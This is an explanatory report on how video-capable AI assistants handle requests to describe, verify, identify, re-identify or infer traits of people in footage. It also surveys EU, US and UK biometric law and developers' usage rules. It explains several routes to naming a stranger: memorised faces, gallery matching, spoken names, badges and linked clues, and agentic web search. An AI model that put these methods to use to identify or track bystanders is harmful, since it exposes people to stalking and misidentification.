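# How a video-capable AI assistant should respond to requests about identifiable people in footage

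## What a request about a person in footage asks for

A video-capable AI assistant takes a recording and a typed or spoken request, and replies in words. Home cameras and general chat products are sold with this ability, and police forces, shops and families all hold footage they have no time to watch, much of it showing people. A correct answer about someone in the footage can help find a missing child, but it can also help a stalker find a victim, and a wrong answer can put suspicion on a stranger. How an assistant should respond depends first on what the user is asking for, and requests that sound alike in everyday language can differ greatly.

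### Five requests about one clip

Suppose a doorbell camera records forty seconds of video at 9:40 p.m. A visitor in a dark coat comes up the path, stumbles on the step, rings twice, says "It's Dan" towards the door, waits and leaves. The householder gives the clip to an assistant and makes five requests.

"Describe the visitor" asks for *description*, an account of what the picture and sound contain: the coat, the stumble, the two rings, the words. "Is it my brother?" asks for *verification*, a one-to-one check of whether the person in the footage is a particular person already named. The assistant needs something to compare the visitor with, such as a photograph of the brother. "Who is it?" asks for *identification*, a one-to-many search for a name or other unique identity to attach to the person. This need not be a legal name. Google's *Familiar face detection*, a help page for its Nest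 cameras, suggests labels such as "mail carrier", which within one household picks out one person as well as a name would.

"Find every other clip with this visitor" asks for *re-identification*, which means finding the same person again in other frames, cameras or recordings, with or without a name. Tracking a person consists of re-identifying them. "Does the visitor look drunk or dangerous?" asks for *trait inference*, a conclusion about a person from appearance or behaviour. Such traits include age, ethnicity, health, emotion and intent, so an answer that opens with "a man of about sixty" already contains an inference. The footage shows the visitor stumbling, but a loose step or a bad knee would look the same as drunkenness. An assistant that reports drunkenness has therefore made an *ungrounded inference*, a conclusion that neither the footage nor the prompt justifies.

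Real products mix these types. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, offers a feature that recognises saved visitors, and its *Familiar Faces* help page describes a filter that shows every video of a chosen person, which is re-identification under a name. Repeated verification can also become identification, as when a user asks "Is it X?" about each of fifty neighbours.

### From video file to answer

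Processing starts by discarding most of the video. Google's *Video understanding*, the developers' guide to its Gemini models, gives a default sampling rate of one frame per second, which reduces a forty-second clip filmed at 30 frames per second from 1,200 frames to 40. Google warns that fast action may lose detail, and the stumble on the step could easily fall between two sampled frames. Developers can set a higher rate, at a higher cost.

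An encoder, a neural network that converts pictures into numbers, then turns each frame into tokens, the units of input that a language model processes. Gemini uses 66 or 258 tokens for a frame, depending on the resolution setting, and 32 for each second of sound. In Anthropic's Claude models, which take only still images, one token covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, according to the equivalent guide, *Vision*. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels therefore uses ⌈1920/28⌉ × ⌈1080/28⌉ = 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. A face 56 pixels across, a plausible size for someone halfway down a garden path, fills about four.

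Software next puts the pieces in order of time. *OmniScope* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the system cuts picture and sound into windows of fixed length, places the sound tokens beside the picture tokens from the same window, and joins the windows in sequence. The words "It's Dan" therefore sit next to the frames in which the visitor is speaking. Some models also receive the time as text. Qwen3-VL, for example, gets a label such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of video tokens (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). When a model has no video input, researchers do this by hand. For *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, they gave GPT-5 one labelled frame per second, and for clips longer than 80 seconds they pasted four frames into each image.

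The model reads on-screen text, such as a name badge, a number plate or the lettering on a van, as part of the picture. The user's prompt and any instructions from the business that built the product join the same sequence, and the model writes its answer one token at a time from all of it. Sound contributes a good deal to those answers. On *OmniCompass* (2026), a benchmark of video understanding, adding audio to the frames raised the question-answering scores of four models by 18.6% to 28.1%.

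Long recordings need a different procedure, which Google calls agentic. The model chooses which parts of the video, audio or transcript to load, examines them, and then loads more. Searching weeks of doorbell clips requires a procedure like this or an index that another system has already built.

Nowhere in this sequence is there a face-recognition step that an engineer could simply switch off. A name can enter at several points.

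### Four routes to a name

One way a model can identify a person is by recalling their face from training. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) gave the first systematic evidence of this, using CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers gave CLIP several photographs of one person and a long list of candidate names. If it kept choosing the right name, they concluded that the person had been in the training data. The method worked even when each person appeared only 75 times among 2.8 million captioned images.

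Models are more likely to recall the faces of famous people. *NAMESAKES* (2026) reports a moderate correlation, between 0.36 and 0.53, between a person's fame and the chance that a model has memorised their face, although the models tested generate images rather than describe them. Recall also varies among famous people. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the open-weight model InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in four photographs out of four and Lionel Messi in none, twice calling him Cristiano Ronaldo.

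A recalled name may not come from the face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the public figure's face in well-known photographs with a synthetic one and asked models who was in the picture. The models still gave the original person's name in up to 72.7% of responses. Most doorbell visitors are neither famous nor standing in a famous scene, so recall is of little use to the householder, and a name recalled this way would probably be a guess.

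The second route, matching against a gallery, works for anyone whose picture somebody has stored. A specialised network converts a face into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers designed to be similar for two images of the same person. The system compares the embedding of the face it is trying to identify, the *probe*, with the embeddings of a collection of known faces, the *gallery*. A common measure of similarity between a probe embedding *p* and a gallery embedding *g* is the cosine of the angle between them, *p·g* / (|*p*||*g*|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the best score clears a threshold, the system returns the name attached to that gallery entry. Verification uses the same calculation to compare the probe with a single entry.

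*LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test of questions about films, applies the procedure to film. The researchers embedded cast photographs, detected faces at six frames per second and linked each face's appearances within a shot into a track. They named a track only if it was close enough to one character and clearly closer to that character than to any other, and labelled the rest "Unknown". They drew the names onto the frames before passing the frames to the language model, so the model could use a name without recognising anyone.

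*Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (Li and Shi, 2026) shows why the work is divided that way. In a test of picking the right person out of twenty from photographs taken at different ages, a general vision-language model's own tokens gave the correct match 54% of the time, and a dedicated face encoder did so 81% of the time. But when the face encoder was given a whole photograph of two people, it found the intended one only 5% of the time, compared with 96% when a vision-language model located that person first. The face encoder's recall also fell as the gallery grew. Ring's gallery is small, with at most 50 profiles named by the account owner. Ring lists distance, masks, poor light and quick movement among the causes of misidentification.

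*Contextual identification* means naming a person from clues other than the face, such as a badge, a uniform, a tattoo, a place or a companion. Speech may be the richest source. *As the Story Unfolds* (Gui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match a name spoken in a film to the right person on screen without a cast list. In 70% of the test questions another character addressed the person by name, in 12% the person gave their own name, and in 2% the clue was written text such as a name badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82% correctly. It scored 80% on a small set of clips from films released after its training data ended, so memory of the films cannot explain the result.

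These figures probably overstate how well the method works on doorbell footage, which lacks the careful introductions that filmmakers give their characters. Gui and colleagues also report that when the person named is absent, models tend to give the name to somebody on screen. If the visitor had asked "Is Dan in?", a model making this mistake would have identified the visitor as Dan.

Models can also identify a person by linking several clues. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records built for 40 invented people to test whether models could link scattered items to one of them, for instance by going from a face to a location to an identity. About 60% of widely used models could make such links, with accuracy of up to 80%.

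In the last route, the assistant calls a tool and reports the text that comes back. It can send a frame to a face-search service, which does gallery matching on someone else's collection, or search the web using what it has read in the footage. The evidence on search tools comes mostly from related tasks. *AgentDoxx* (2026) gave anonymised interviews to agents with web search and measured how well they could identify the speaker. It describes the step from GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025 to GPT-5.6-Terra in July 2026 as "a qualitative shift" in this ability. It also cautions that, without known true identities, a correct identification is hard to tell from a plausible false one. A householder who receives a single name from an assistant has the same difficulty.

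A safeguard against one way of identifying a person leaves other ways available. A model trained not to name celebrities can still read a name badge, and deleting a face gallery doesn't prevent a web search. Some developers therefore state a rule about identification itself. According to Anthropic's guide, for example, Claude refuses to name people in images.

### What video adds to a photograph

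A photograph gives one view of a face, but video adds ways to recognise a person whose face is turned away. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that re-identification systems use clothing, gait and carried items as well as faces. Recognising gait requires frequent frames. A walking stride takes about a second, so an assistant that samples one frame a second gets roughly one still per stride, which shows far less of the gait than a purpose-built tracker captures by using every frame.

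A voice can identify a person much as a face can. Li and Shi point out that a written note such as "a male voice, mid-30s, slight Eastern-European accent" fits thousands of speakers, while a voice embedding can tell them apart. Gui and colleagues built a system that switches to voice when the face match is too weak.

Their system also shows that naming a person once can identify them in earlier footage. It keeps a record for each recurring person, named or not, and when dialogue supplies a name, it attaches that name to the whole record. The heroine of *Juno*, for example, is on screen from the first shot but isn't named for seven minutes. In the same way, one "It's Dan" could label every clip of the visitor that the householder has stored.

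Stored clips also reveal a person's routine. Google's *Gemini for Home* announcement gives "What time did the kids get home?" as an example of a question about a home camera's history. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* says that searching for a saved person returns every event in which a camera detected that person's face, including events with other people present. A few weeks of these results show when the person usually comes and goes, and who is with them.

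Finally, video adds information about place, since a moving camera records streets, shopfronts and house numbers. Even a still can reveal where it was taken. The same review reports that OpenAI's o3 model, with web search and image zoom, located photographs of people at private homes with a median error of 1.09 kilometres.

General assistants are still uneven at following one person through a long recording. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), researchers swapped the character's name in questions about television episodes, and three open models changed their answers only 4% to 31% of the time, which suggests their answers mostly didn't depend on who the question was about. Systems built for the purpose do better. Gui and colleagues' pipeline recovered 63% of each film's five main characters, compared with 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro given the whole film.

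### Whose footage, and whose interests

The same five requests arrive with three kinds of footage.

| | Surveillance footage | Bodycam footage | Personal video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who records | A shop, landlord, transport agency or householder, with a fixed camera that runs unattended | A police officer on duty | A private person with a phone or smart glasses |
| Who appears | Anyone who passes | Suspects, victims, witnesses, and people inside homes that the officer enters | Family and friends, with strangers in the background |
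| Who holds the file | The camera's owner, often on a vendor's servers | The police agency; courts and sometimes the public obtain copies | The person who filmed, and any platform they post it on |
| What the recorded person can expect | Perhaps a sign, seldom a choice | An officer in plain view, but little say over recording or release | Friends can object; a stranger may never notice |

A doorbell camera does not fit the table neatly, because it works like surveillance but a private person runs it and decides whom to name. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that face matching happens in the cloud. When asked whether it would seek consent from anyone besides camera owners, Ring pointed to its customers' duty to follow the law. It also said it could not list every camera on which a given face had appeared, even if compelled to. Ring still adds a visitor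 whom nobody names to the owner's library as a "New Face", and deletes that entry after 30 days without another sighting. People nearby may get even less notice from wearable cameras. Meta's *Multimodal generative AI systems* (2023), which explains the AI in its Ray-Ban glasses, mentions one signal to them, a small light that shows when the camera is in use.

Four parties have a stake in the answer. The *user* makes the request and wants it met. The user may not be the person who filmed, since anyone with a copy of the doorbell clip can ask who the visitor is, including someone the visitor is hiding from. A *bystander* is a person in the footage who is not the user and has not agreed to the analysis. The visitor is a bystander, even if he turns out to be the brother. Bystanders usually want to stay unnamed, though a lost child or an injured man on the doorstep may badly need to be identified.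 All bystanders have an interest in not being mistaken for someone else.

The *operator* is the business or agency that builds a product on a model and sets its instructions. It may know things that the model cannot check, for example that every face in its gallery belongs to an employee who consented, but it also has a commercial interest in the product. The *developer* trains the model and chooses its default behaviour. Google is both developer and operator for its Nest cameras. The same default has to apply to a worried householder and a stalker, because both can send the same clip and the same request.

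## What privacy and biometric law allows

Europe and the United States apply their strictest privacy rules to measuring a face and looser ones to naming the person by other means. A shop that turned the doorbell visitor's face into an embedding and searched a gallery for a match would usually need his consent in the European Union and in Illinois. If an assistant read his name off his jacket, the consent rules for biometric data would not apply. Several laws exempt people who act for purely private purposes, so a shopkeeper or a developer often has duties that a private user does not.

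### When footage becomes biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a clip of a visitor whose name nobody yet knows. Whoever decides why and how to process that information is its *controller* and needs one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6. Camera owners mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which does not apply if the interests of the people filmed outweigh the owner's.

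Article 9 is stricter and prohibits processing *special categories* of data, including health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Biometric data count as a special category when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely. In *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*, the European Data Protection Board (2020) derives three conditions from this rule and the definition in Article 4(14). The data must concern physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, result from specific technical processing, and be intended to identify a person uniquely. An ordinary recording does not meet the second condition, even if it clearly shows a face.

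The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, uses shops to show when Article 9 applies. A shop that estimates customers' age and sex to choose an advertisement stays outside Article 9, as long as it creates no face templates (stored measurements such as embeddings) that could single anyone out. A shop that recognises returning customers by their faces falls under Article 9 from the start, even if it never learns their names. Article 9 therefore covers re-identifying people by face as well as identifying them. It also covers verification, since the definition includes data that "allow or confirm" who someone is.

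A face search also affects people nobody is looking for. In another of the Board's examples, a hotel wants its cameras to recognise VIPs who have agreed to it. The hotel also needs every other guest's consent, because the system has to measure every face to find the VIPs. A request to "find every other clip with this visitor" likewise involves measuring the faces of the postman and the neighbours.

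The exceptions to Article 9 are narrow for camera owners. The Board expects private bodies to need explicit consent in most cases, even for security. Walking into a camera's view counts neither as consent nor as making one's data public. An exception for "vital interests" might cover an injured man on the doorstep, but the camera owner would have to show that identifying him was absolutely necessary and that he was incapable of consenting.

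Inferring traits from footage can trigger Article 9 even without any face measurement. According to the European Data Protection Board, the article applies when footage is processed to deduce special category data, such as the political opinions of people pictured at a strike. The Board does not automatically treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as health data, so an assistant can report the wheelchair more safely than it can suggest a diagnosis.

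Whether an assistant meets the three conditions depends on how it identifies the person. Matching a face against a gallery meets all three, but reading a name badge does not, because a badge is not a bodily characteristic. Recognizing a face from training is harder to classify. A developer could argue that the model converts a face into tokens the same way it converts the rest of the image, so it does no processing specific to faces. A regulator could answer that the user asked who the person was and the model used the face to reply. No court appears to have decided the point.

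These definitions could still change. The EU is negotiating a package of amendments to its digital laws, the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member governments' position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments want to keep the present definition of personal data and must now negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would add an exception for biometric verification, but only where the person being verified has sole control of the data or the means of verification, so it would not help a householder who wants to check a visitor's face.

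### The home camera and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person engaged in "purely personal or household activity". The leading case on home cameras concerns František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner who put up a camera after attackers had broken his windows several times. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke another window in October 2007, the police used the recording to identify two suspects. One of them complained, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš.

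The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2014 that the exemption did not protect Ryneš. The Court's *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) explains that a camera covering public space points outwards from the owner's private setting, so its use is not purely personal. The Court left the Czech courts to weigh Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his home and family, and did not hold that the filming was unlawful. The ruling applied a directive that the GDPR has since replaced.

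A doorbell camera that films the pavement is in much the same position. Many doorbells record only when something moves, which might matter. FRA's *CJEU*, a case page from the EU's fundamental-rights agency, reproduces the operative wording, which concerns video stored "on a continuous recording device". The difference is a weak basis for an exemption, though, because the Court's reasoning depended on where the camera pointed.

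The exemption applies more readily to hand-held video than to fixed cameras. In the Board's examples, it covers a tourist who films a holiday and shows the video to friends, and a mountain biker who uses a helmet camera in a remote area. It does not cover footage published to an unlimited audience. Soon after the judgment, Woods (2014) suggested in *Bringing data protection home* that the ruling might extend beyond fixed cameras to private people's use of recording devices in public. A person who films a stranger on a train and privately asks an assistant for the stranger's name can therefore argue that the exemption applies, but that argument could fail.

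The GDPR's household exemption protects people who use a tool for private purposes, but the tool's developer cannot rely on it. Recital 18, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, states that the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for household processing.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, bans certain practices. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date and added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The new bans cover AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Four of the older bans are relevant to people in footage. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),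 a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives their wording.

| Practice | What Article 5 bans | Exceptions in the ban itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped face databases | Creating or expanding a face-recognition database by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Emotion inference | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sensitive categorisation | Using biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, union membership, religious or philosophical convictions, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
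| Real-time police identification | Identifying people remotely, without significant delay, in publicly accessible places | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life and terrorist threats; suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The bans depend heavily on setting and method. Article 5 bars a shop manager from using AI to judge from video whether a cashier is angry, but not whether a customer is. The ban on sensitive categorisation applies to inferences from biometric data, such as the measured shape of a face, so guessing a woman's religion from her headscarf probably falls outside it. The GDPR's rule on deducing special categories would still apply.

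The scope of "biometric data" is uncertain. The AI Act's definition omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow unique identification, which suggests a wider meaning, but Recital 14 calls for interpreting the term in light of the GDPR.

A request such as "Does he look dangerous?" comes close to a fifth ban, on using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. An officer may therefore ask whether a bodycam clip shows a suspect holding a knife, but should not ask whether he looks like a burglar.

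Even when an exception applies, police must meet further conditions to use real-time identification. Their country must have passed a law that permits it, and they must complete a fundamental-rights assessment and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases police may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

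### Searching recorded footage

An assistant usually receives a saved file, so the real-time ban rarely applies. The AI Act classes a system that searches recorded footage by face as *post-remote biometric identification*, which it regulates as high-risk but does not ban. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the rules for police. Officers searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must request permission, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative one whose decisions a court can review. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. Every search must be linked to an offence, the threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a missing person, and officers may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

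Under a large exception to the permission rule, police do not need permission to use the system for the first identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. An example is the request "Who is the man in this theft clip?"

These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, the date set by the July 2026 amendments. If a police system is already on the market by then, its provider and the police have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. In the meantime, officers must follow the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police. According to the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the directive allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and a basis in law. The preamble adds that searches should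 use a closed set of legally acquired footage. Opt-outs exempt Denmark, and in some cases Ireland, from the Act's rules on police identification in both live and recorded footage.

The definition of remote identification also covers only systems that compare a person's biometric data with a reference database. An officer who asked an assistant to work out a name from a van's lettering and a spoken greeting would not be using such a system, even if the answer led to an arrest.

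### Illinois, Texas and Washington

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and only some states regulate biometric data. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), a private entity that wants to obtain a scan of someone's face geometry must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, penalties run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled a class action under the law for $650 million in 2021.

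BIPA's force comes from private lawsuits. Any "aggrieved" person may sue, and in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of the law is enough, without any further injury. The same court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan counted as a separate violation, which White Castle estimated could have cost it more than $17 billion. Illinois legislators responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits a person to one recovery from an entity that repeatedly collects their data by the same method. The amendment also allows electronic signatures on the release.

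The Texas and Washington laws resemble BIPA in subject but differ in who can enforce them and in how they treat theft.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Obtaining a scan of face geometry, a voiceprint or another listed identifier | Capturing such an identifier for a commercial purpose | Entering an identifier in a database for a commercial purpose |
| Requirement | Written notice and written release | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
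| Who may sue | Any aggrieved person | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Theft prevention | No exception | An exception, since January 2026, for AI used against illegal activity | Exempt as a "security purpose" |

Texas can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and in 2024 Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle the state's claims over face recognition in photographs. Washington's 2017 law does little to regulate footage because its definition of a biometric identifier excludes video recordings and data generated from them. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers biometric data more broadly and lets individuals sue.

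Lawyers still disagree about how far these laws apply to new technology. BIPA excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to face measurements taken from photographs. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the "face signatures" Facebook computed for non-users were not biometric identifiers, because Facebook could not identify anyone from them. A developer could make the same argument about the tokens in a vision-language model. That argument would be much weaker if a claimant showed the model naming people from their faces.

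### American police and bodycams

BIPA does not apply to state and local agencies, or to contractors when working for them. Police use of face recognition therefore depends on other state laws, which vary widely. Maine's 2021 law bars most government face searches, with an exception for serious crimes where police have probable cause. Washington requires a warrant for real-time identification and persistent tracking, with exceptions such as emergencies. Maryland's 2024 law limits face searches to listed crimes and forbids officers to rely on a match alone for probable cause.

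Few states have written rules specifically for bodycams. Oregon requires police agencies to prohibit analysing bodycam recordings with face recognition or other biometric matching, and New Hampshire also restricts it. California banned it in 2020 but let the ban expire at the start of 2023.

These laws were written for matching software. An Oregon officer who asked an assistant to match a bodycam face against booking photographs would violate the state's ban. Asking the assistant to list every name spoken in the recording could identify the same person without biometric matching. In states with no such rule, the limits come mainly from department policy and court rulings on whether particular searches or arrests were constitutional.

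### The British position

The UK kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), after leaving the EU, and Article 9 of the UK version contains the same prohibition on processing special categories of data. In *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021), a county court found that an Oxfordshire householder had breached data protection law with his home cameras, partly because they could pick up neighbours' conversations from a considerable distance.

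The main authority for police is the *Bridges* judgment of August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal found the use unlawful, chiefly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. But the court rejected the claim that the two deployments' effect on Bridges was out of proportion to their benefits, so clearer rules could make similar deployments lawful.

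Police have continued to use live face recognition under revised policies. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. The consultation covered live cameras, searches of recorded images, and tools that infer emotion or behaviour, so a future law could apply to some questions about a person's traits as well as to identification.

### What the Clearview rulings decided

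Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites, computed a face embedding for each and sold police a tool for searching them. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022 for breaching the GDPR, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They held that a photograph's presence on a public website does not entitle a company to turn it into biometric data. Clearview has no establishment in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it.

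British litigation has centred on that question of jurisdiction. The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and a tribunal overturned the decision a year later because the company's clients were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction and sent the case back.

American cases mostly ended in settlements. In 2022 Clearview settled a BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge approved a class settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company's value. An Illinois trial court had earlier refused to dismiss the ACLU's case on free-speech grounds, but no higher court decided in the litigation whether collecting public photographs for face search is protected speech.

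The free-speech argument had some success in Canada. In 2025 an Alberta judge upheld the privacy commissioner's order against Clearview but found that the province's consent rules restricted the use of publicly available internet material more than the constitution allows.

Organisations that use such a service can face penalties too. Sweden's regulator fined the national police authority in 2021 after officers used Clearview to search for people, and the Dutch regulator warned that using it was illegal. An operator that connects an assistant to a face-search tool should expect the same scrutiny, even if another company scraped the images.

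### User, operator or developer

The GDPR assigns duties according to what each party decides. A shop that uploads footage for its own purposes is a controller. A developer that processes the clip only on the shop's instructions is a processor, with narrower duties. If the developer keeps the clip to improve its models, it becomes a controller for that use. An operator that offers shops a "find this person" feature, with its own gallery and settings, may be a joint controller with them. In a consumer chat product, the household exemption may cover the user, leaving the developer as the only party with GDPR duties.

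The AI Act divides responsibility between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. The Act's term "operator" is wider than the one used here and includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. People engaged in personal, non-professional activity are not deployers, so the householder again has no duties. An employer that points a general assistant at its staff and asks who seems unhappy breaks the emotion ban as a deployer. It is less clear whether the developer also breaks it, because the ban covers placing a system on the market "for this specific purpose", and a general assistant has many purposes. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* says that individual users, developers and businesses must comply themselves.

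BIPA contains no such division. It applies to any private entity that collects or "otherwise obtains" the data, so a claimant can sue the shop, the operator and the developer together and let the court decide which of them obtained the scan. No appellate court appears to have ruled on who is responsible when a general-purpose assistant names a person from uploaded video.

Naming the wrong person creates separate liability. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and in most countries a person falsely accused of theft can sue for defamation. The user who repeats the accusation is the most obvious defendant. Courts have only begun to consider when a developer is liable for a false statement its model generates.

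### A shopkeeper asks for a name

Suppose a shop's camera records a man putting a bottle of whisky under his coat. The shopkeeper uploads the clip to an assistant and asks who the man is.

In Illinois, whether the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies to identifying a thief in footage depends on whether anything scans his face. If the assistant sends the frame to a face-search tool, BIPA requires his written release, with no exception for theft. Without that release, he could sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. BIPA does not apply if the assistant describes his clothes or reads the name on his work jacket. Courts have not yet ruled on whether it applies when the model recalls a name from his face.

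In France the shopkeeper is a controller and cannot use the household exemption. A face search falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, and the man has not consented. The shopkeeper might invoke the exception for legal claims, but regulators have been strict about face recognition in shops. Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning customers to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. According to the AI Act's preamble, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, national authorities have already prohibited remote biometric identification outside law enforcement.

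Reading the jacket is easier to justify, since the shop has a legitimate interest in pursuing the theft. But Article 10 of the GDPR restricts private records about criminal offences, so the shopkeeper could not freely build a list of named thieves. Even uploading the clip needs a legal basis and suitable terms with the developer, because the European Data Protection Board treats each disclosure of footage as separate processing. The safest course is to give the clip to the police. The Board considers this normally lawful when the shopkeeper reasonably suspects a crime, and French police can search the photographs in the national criminal records file by face.

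In an American state with no biometric law, the shopkeeper may generally search for the man's face without anyone's permission. A city may still have its own rule. Portland, Oregon, for example, bans private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices, as it did against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its stores. A shopkeeper who publicly accuses or detains the wrong man risks a lawsuit. But these remedies mostly come after the harm, and none gives the man a right to refuse the search.

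The assistant may receive the same file and the same request in all three places. It cannot tell which law applies without knowing the location and whether the user runs a shop.

### What remains open

One gap in biometric law is tracking people without using their faces. The EU's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so measuring someone's gait to recognise them would qualify. BIPA covers only a fixed list of identifiers, which includes voiceprints but not gait. Tracking someone by describing their red coat and limp, without measuring their gait, would probably fall outside both definitions, but the resulting record of their movements would still be personal data under the GDPR.

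The widest legal gap concerns private individuals who want to identify a stranger. In the EU, a user can claim the household exemption if they film a woman in a café, ask an assistant who she is and tell nobody. The AI Act also imposes no deployer duties on them. Texas regulates only commercial purposes. BIPA, unusually, counts individuals as private entities, so a user in Illinois could in theory owe the woman $1,000 for searching her face. In a state without such a law, the search itself is usually legal, whether the user films with a phone or smart glasses. Stalking and harassment laws generally apply only after the assistant has named her, once the user starts to follow, threaten or repeatedly contact her.

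## What AI developers' published rules say

The law mostly lets private individuals ask who a stranger is, so the developer's own rules are often the main limit on what the assistant may answer. These rules appear in several kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product, and the developer can close the accounts of those who break it. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. Product documentation explains what a particular model or device does, and sometimes contains a rule that appears nowhere else.

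The model can enforce only some of these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. OpenAI therefore also relies on monitoring and account enforcement. It describes its specification as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, so testing is needed to establish whether assistants follow the rules.

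### OpenAI's terms for customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban face-recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They have no specific clause on re-identification, but they forbid customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. The most detailed clauses cover trait inference. Customers may not classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. They also may not infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, or predict crime solely from someone's traits or profile.

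Much of this wording resembles the EU AI Act's list of banned practices, which OpenAI summarises for customers in separate guidance. OpenAI's versions are often broader. Its clause on real-time identification covers every customer, not only police, and makes no exception for finding missing people. Its clause on face databases requires consent for all pictures, not only scraped ones.

Even so, these clauses fit the doorbell clip poorly. A householder who uploads one saved recording and asks "Who is it?" is neither building a database nor identifying anyone in real time. Only the general ban on attempts to compromise other people's privacy might apply. The trait clause, by contrast, is too broad, because age is a personal trait and a strict reader could object to "a man of about sixty" in an ordinary description.

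In November, OpenAI added law enforcement to the purposes that require its approval under its *Usage policies*. The 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence purposes. OpenAI can approve a particular partner for a particular use, under written terms if necessary. Approved customers must preserve human judgement in high-stakes decisions and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance. A detective without approval who uploads bodycam footage for a case therefore breaks the policy, even if he asks only for a description.

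### The Model Spec's privacy rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a separate privacy rule. It tells the assistant to withhold private or sensitive details about a person, even those anyone could find on the internet. The rule has *root* authority, the highest of five levels, so neither an operator nor a user can override it. An employer can't switch it off by telling the model that everyone at the staff entrance has consented. But the employer's statement could still change what the rule requires, because OpenAI says that whether information is private "depends in part on context".

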